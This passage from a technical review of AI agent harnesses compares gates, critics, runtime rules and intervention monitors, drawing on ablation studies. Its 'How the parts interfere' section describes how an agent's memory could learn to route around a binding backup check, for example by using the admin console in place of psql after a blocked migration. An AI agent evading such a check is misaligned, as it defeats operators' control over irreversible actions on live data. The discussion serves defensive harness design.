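A check can pay for itself by raising the success rate. If it adds a share *x* to the cost of an attempt and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, then

cost per solved task = (1 + *x*) / *s*

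The limit on attempts cancels out of this formula because it reduces the average number of attempts and the share of solved tasks in the same proportion. Without checks, each solved task takes 1 / 0.5 = 2 units. Checks on five actions break even if they raise the success rate from 50% to 55%, but checks on all 40 would have to raise it to 90%. This formula is a fair test for a critic or a lesson, but it would undervalue the binding check on the migration, which is meant to prevent damage.

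Checking more actions also causes more interruptions. Suppose an evaluator wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and its errors are independent. If it checks five harmless actions per attempt, it will block at least one of them in about 10% of attempts. If it checks 40, the figure rises to about 55%.

### Whether two checks add up

When two checks are combined, their gains may overlap, or one check may help only when the other is present. Two of the published systems tested their two parts separately and together, so their results show which happened.

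One is the agent in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, which works in ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation of elementary science experiments. A small model proposes most actions, and a larger one plans when the small one gets stuck. The paper adds a memory of past episodes and the module described earlier, which has a gate that checks every action and a critic that steps in when progress stalls. The gate is a program that compares each proposed action with the simulation's list of currently valid actions, repairs small mismatches and drops actions it can't repair. Other fixed rules detect signs of stagnation, such as repeated actions with no effect. The critic then writes up to five corrective actions, which also have to pass the gate. The critic can step in at most three times per episode.

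| Version | Score | Tasks completed | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 51.67 | 23.99% | 24.48 |
| Memory | 53.83 | 26.94% | 24.03 |
| Gate and critic | 64.33 | 41.33% | 19.76 |
| Both additions | 64.62 | 43.17% | 19.33 |

Without the memory, the gate dropped an average of 20 actions per episode, while the critic intervened only 1.35 times. The researchers conclude that the gate contributed more than the critic. This is likely, but they never ran the gate without the critic, so the ablation can't confirm it. ScienceWorld also gave the gate an unusual advantage by supplying a complete list of valid actions, but nobody can give the billing agent a complete list of safe migrations.

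The robot planner in *Learning from Trials and Errors* reflects both before and after acting. Before each action, it generates several candidates, a model scores each from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Afterwards, another copy of the model assesses the result. At milestones, such as leaving a room, it also reassesses earlier actions in light of what has happened since. The system then uses these assessments to update the weights of both the model that proposes actions and the one that scores them. The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks and on fitting objects into a cupboard.

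| Test and its two parts | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Sum of the separate gains | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld score: memory; gate and critic | 51.67 | 53.83 | 64.33 | 64.62 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Household tasks solved (%): before acting; after acting | 10.40 | 12.52 | 11.45 | 33.65 | 3.2 | 23.3 |
| Cupboard objects placed (%): before acting; after acting | 44.5 | 45.2 | 53.5 | 60.2 | 9.7 | 15.7 |

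In ScienceWorld, the two additions overlapped slightly, and the memory added only 0.3 points once the gate and critic were in place. The robot's two kinds of reflection depended on each other. The researchers explain that scores given before acting stay overconfident unless corrected, and that learning afterwards achieves little if the robot chose its actions poorly. On household tasks with several dependent steps, the robot did worse when it reflected only after acting (3.17%) than when it didn't reflect (11.1%).

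The full system takes about three times as long per step. Given three times as many steps, the version without reflection solved 8.46% of the household tasks, so extra time to act did not explain the gain. The timing of the lessons also mattered. Training on an assessment of every step instead of on hindsight at milestones gave 15.6% success, with about four times the overhead. Because this system changes the model's weights, its results may not apply to written lessons.

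Most studies remove one part at a time from the finished system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the result of each removal holds only for the configuration in which it was tested. Estimating how the parts interact takes a factorial experiment, which tests them in different combinations. With three checks, each either on or off, that means testing eight versions of the system.

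There is therefore little evidence for a design like the billing agent's. None of the four combined systems described here has all three of its parts (written lessons, a critic of finished outputs and a binding check on dangerous actions), so their ablations can't show whether the combination beats its parts. They also ran mainly in simulations or disposable containers, where a wrong action does no harm beyond a failed task. A builder can keep the binding check in every version, since the risk to live data requires it, and test four versions of the agent instead of eight: one with a critic, one with lessons, one with both and one with neither.

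### Turning observed failures into runtime rules

A lesson that proves right repeatedly can become a rule that the harness applies at the right moment, instead of advice that the agent may ignore. PreFlect also reuses past failures, but it applies them to plans. In FIRE, Agarwal and Jain apply them while the agent is working. They built their rules in this order:

1. Run the agent twice on each task and look for failures where it was capable of succeeding, for example because its other attempt passed.
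2. Group the failures by cause, and find a state that the harness can observe before each kind of failure.
3. Write one condition that reads the task description and decides whether the rule applies, and another that follows the agent's actions and decides when it fires.
4. Choose whether the rule gives an instruction or denies the action, and limit how often it may repeat.
5. Test the rule on tasks that need it and on similar tasks that don't. Narrow it or drop it if it does harm.

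One rule closely resembles the billing agent's backup check. When the task is to recover a damaged database, the rule blocks any command that could alter the original until the agent has copied the database and its companion files. An early version missed databases that the agent opened through Python. On the tasks this rule covers, the agent passed all four attempts with the final rules and three of four without them. That difference is too small to show that the rule helped the agent pass, though the rule did get it to make the copy every time.

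The controlled experiment described earlier used tasks that the rules were designed for. Agarwal and Jain also ran 87 command-line tasks twice with each of three GPT-5.6 models, listed here in order of price.

| Model | Tasks where a rule fired | Solved on both attempts, without rules | With rules | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 12 | 50.6% | 54.0% | −5.2% |
| Terra | 15 | 55.2% | 60.9% | +0.9% |
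| Sol | 81 | 64.4% | 73.6% | +47.7% |

The rules seem to make success more repeatable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Average success per attempt rose by 3.4 to 6.3 points, but all three 95% intervals include zero. With Terra, 21 tasks improved and 11 got worse. Each model had its own set of rules, so the table can't show whether Sol gained more because its rules were broader, though they were clearly more expensive.

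Agarwal and Jain dropped several broad rules, including one that told the agent to verify its work more thoroughly, because the rules either had no effect or tended to be triggered on tasks that then failed. They did not test the final set with one group of rules removed at a time, so the contribution of each group is unknown. Writing the rules took expert judgment, and they did not record how many hours it took. Both co-founded the company that develops the software behind the rules.

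A binding check is still useful when an agent knows the rules better. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that learns hidden rules of its environment and must also get its code approved before running it. When the researchers removed the approval layer, the agent still completed 80% of tasks, but the share of runs that followed the policy fell from 95% to 90%. When they removed the learned rules instead, completion fell to 55% and compliance to 85%. These figures are all multiples of five, as they would be in a test of only 20 tasks, so the drop in compliance without the approval layer may reflect a single task.

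### When to interrupt and with what

An advisory critic can hold its feedback until there is a good reason to interrupt the agent. To study what counts as a good reason, Li and colleagues took 1,864 trajectories from two open models on three benchmarks. They tried four kinds of feedback at every step except the last, letting the agent continue to the end each time. The feedback was a reflection by the agent's own model, a critique based on tools, a next action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on a list of past failures. This produced a table of about 82,000 alternative endings.

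On the app tasks, all four kinds of feedback did harm when given at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The average loss was up to 0.14 with one model and 0.32 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's uncertainty predicted failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but the signals that best predicted failure weren't the best at identifying the step where feedback would help. In runs that feedback could rescue, it helped most around the middle, while the agent's first mistake usually came in the last third, so finding that mistake didn't identify the best step either.

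Li and colleagues used the table to train a monitor, VoS, that predicts the gain from intervening at each step. It intervenes at most once in a run, and only if the predicted gain passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor would interrupt no more than a chosen share (between 5% and 30%) of the successful runs in its training data. VoS can intervene during a run, or wait for the run to finish and return to an earlier step. Returning to an earlier step requires an environment that the harness can rewind, such as the billing agent's test copy.

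VoS improved the agents' scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by 1.0 to 25.9 points and by 7.8 on average. Intervening in every run was much riskier and lowered one model's score on the app tasks by 9.9 points. Some of the gain from VoS came from running part of the task again. In one household setting, Li and colleagues found that VoS raised the score by 10.7 points, which was 5.0 more than rewinding to the same step with no message.

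The monitor could also choose among the four kinds of feedback at each step. In five of six comparisons, this did no better than always giving the advice based on past failures. A builder can therefore start with one kind of feedback and concentrate on when to give it. Building VoS takes a lot of compute because it requires rerunning the agent from every step, and it needs token probabilities that many commercial models don't provide.

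*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), by Vasudev and colleagues, recommends letting the agent finish and selecting among the results when interruptions cause more runs to fail than they save. The billing agent could write two patches on separate test copies, and the test results could determine which one to keep. This doesn't work for the live migration, since the company can't run two versions and keep the better one.

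### How the parts interfere

When the harness blocks a command, the agent can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the billing agent proposes the live migration before it has made a backup, and the harness blocks the command. The attempt ends with the job still broken, so the evaluator records a failure. The model that writes the lesson might write that `psql` doesn't work on the live database and that the agent should use the admin console next time. The memory would then contain a way around the binding check, even though the check correctly blocked the command.

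*SafeCoEvo* (2026), a system that updates an agent's memory and its safety guard together, has rules against this. The model that writes the lessons must distinguish safety refusals from ordinary failures such as timeouts, and must never record a way to evade the guard. It also must not treat a refusal alone as evidence that the guard was too strict. If later feedback confirms that a refusal was unnecessary, the lesson can describe when the action is appropriate.

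The billing harness can support such rules by recording "failed", "blocked" and "no verdict" as separate outcomes. After a block, the agent should learn which condition was missing, in this case that a live migration needs a recent backup. It also shouldn't treat every block as correct, because after a false alarm it might learn never to propose a migration.

Lessons also need checking before and after they enter memory. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a memory system that stores lessons only after verifying them, then manages duplicates, outdated entries and contradictions. In its ablation, removing this upkeep lowered success the most, followed by removing the initial verification.

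Checks can also have to share the same limited number of steps. An agent that doesn't know why the harness blocked a call often just repeats it. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for agents that use tools, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. Giving reasons reduced blocked calls across all the models from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to only 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

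Extra criticism can make an agent perform worse. When the ScienceWorld researchers raised the critic's limit from three calls to six, the score fell from 64.33 to 52.95, which removed about nine tenths of the gain from the gate and critic. They warn that a critic used too often can interrupt runs that were going well. Each call can also add five actions, so six calls could use 30 steps of an episode. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), agents in simulated homes sometimes repeatedly explored and confirmed what they had seen without handling any objects. They also did this without the harness, but the researchers suspect that its verification step made the repetition worse.

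Separate limits keep one check from using up the steps that another part of the agent needs. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, fixes the number of retries after a refusal. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a person receives the full history and all the feedback when the retries run out. Besides its limits on attempts and criticism, the billing agent could have two retries after a refused command. If it uses both on the live migration, the engineer should receive the script, the rehearsal results and the reason for each refusal.
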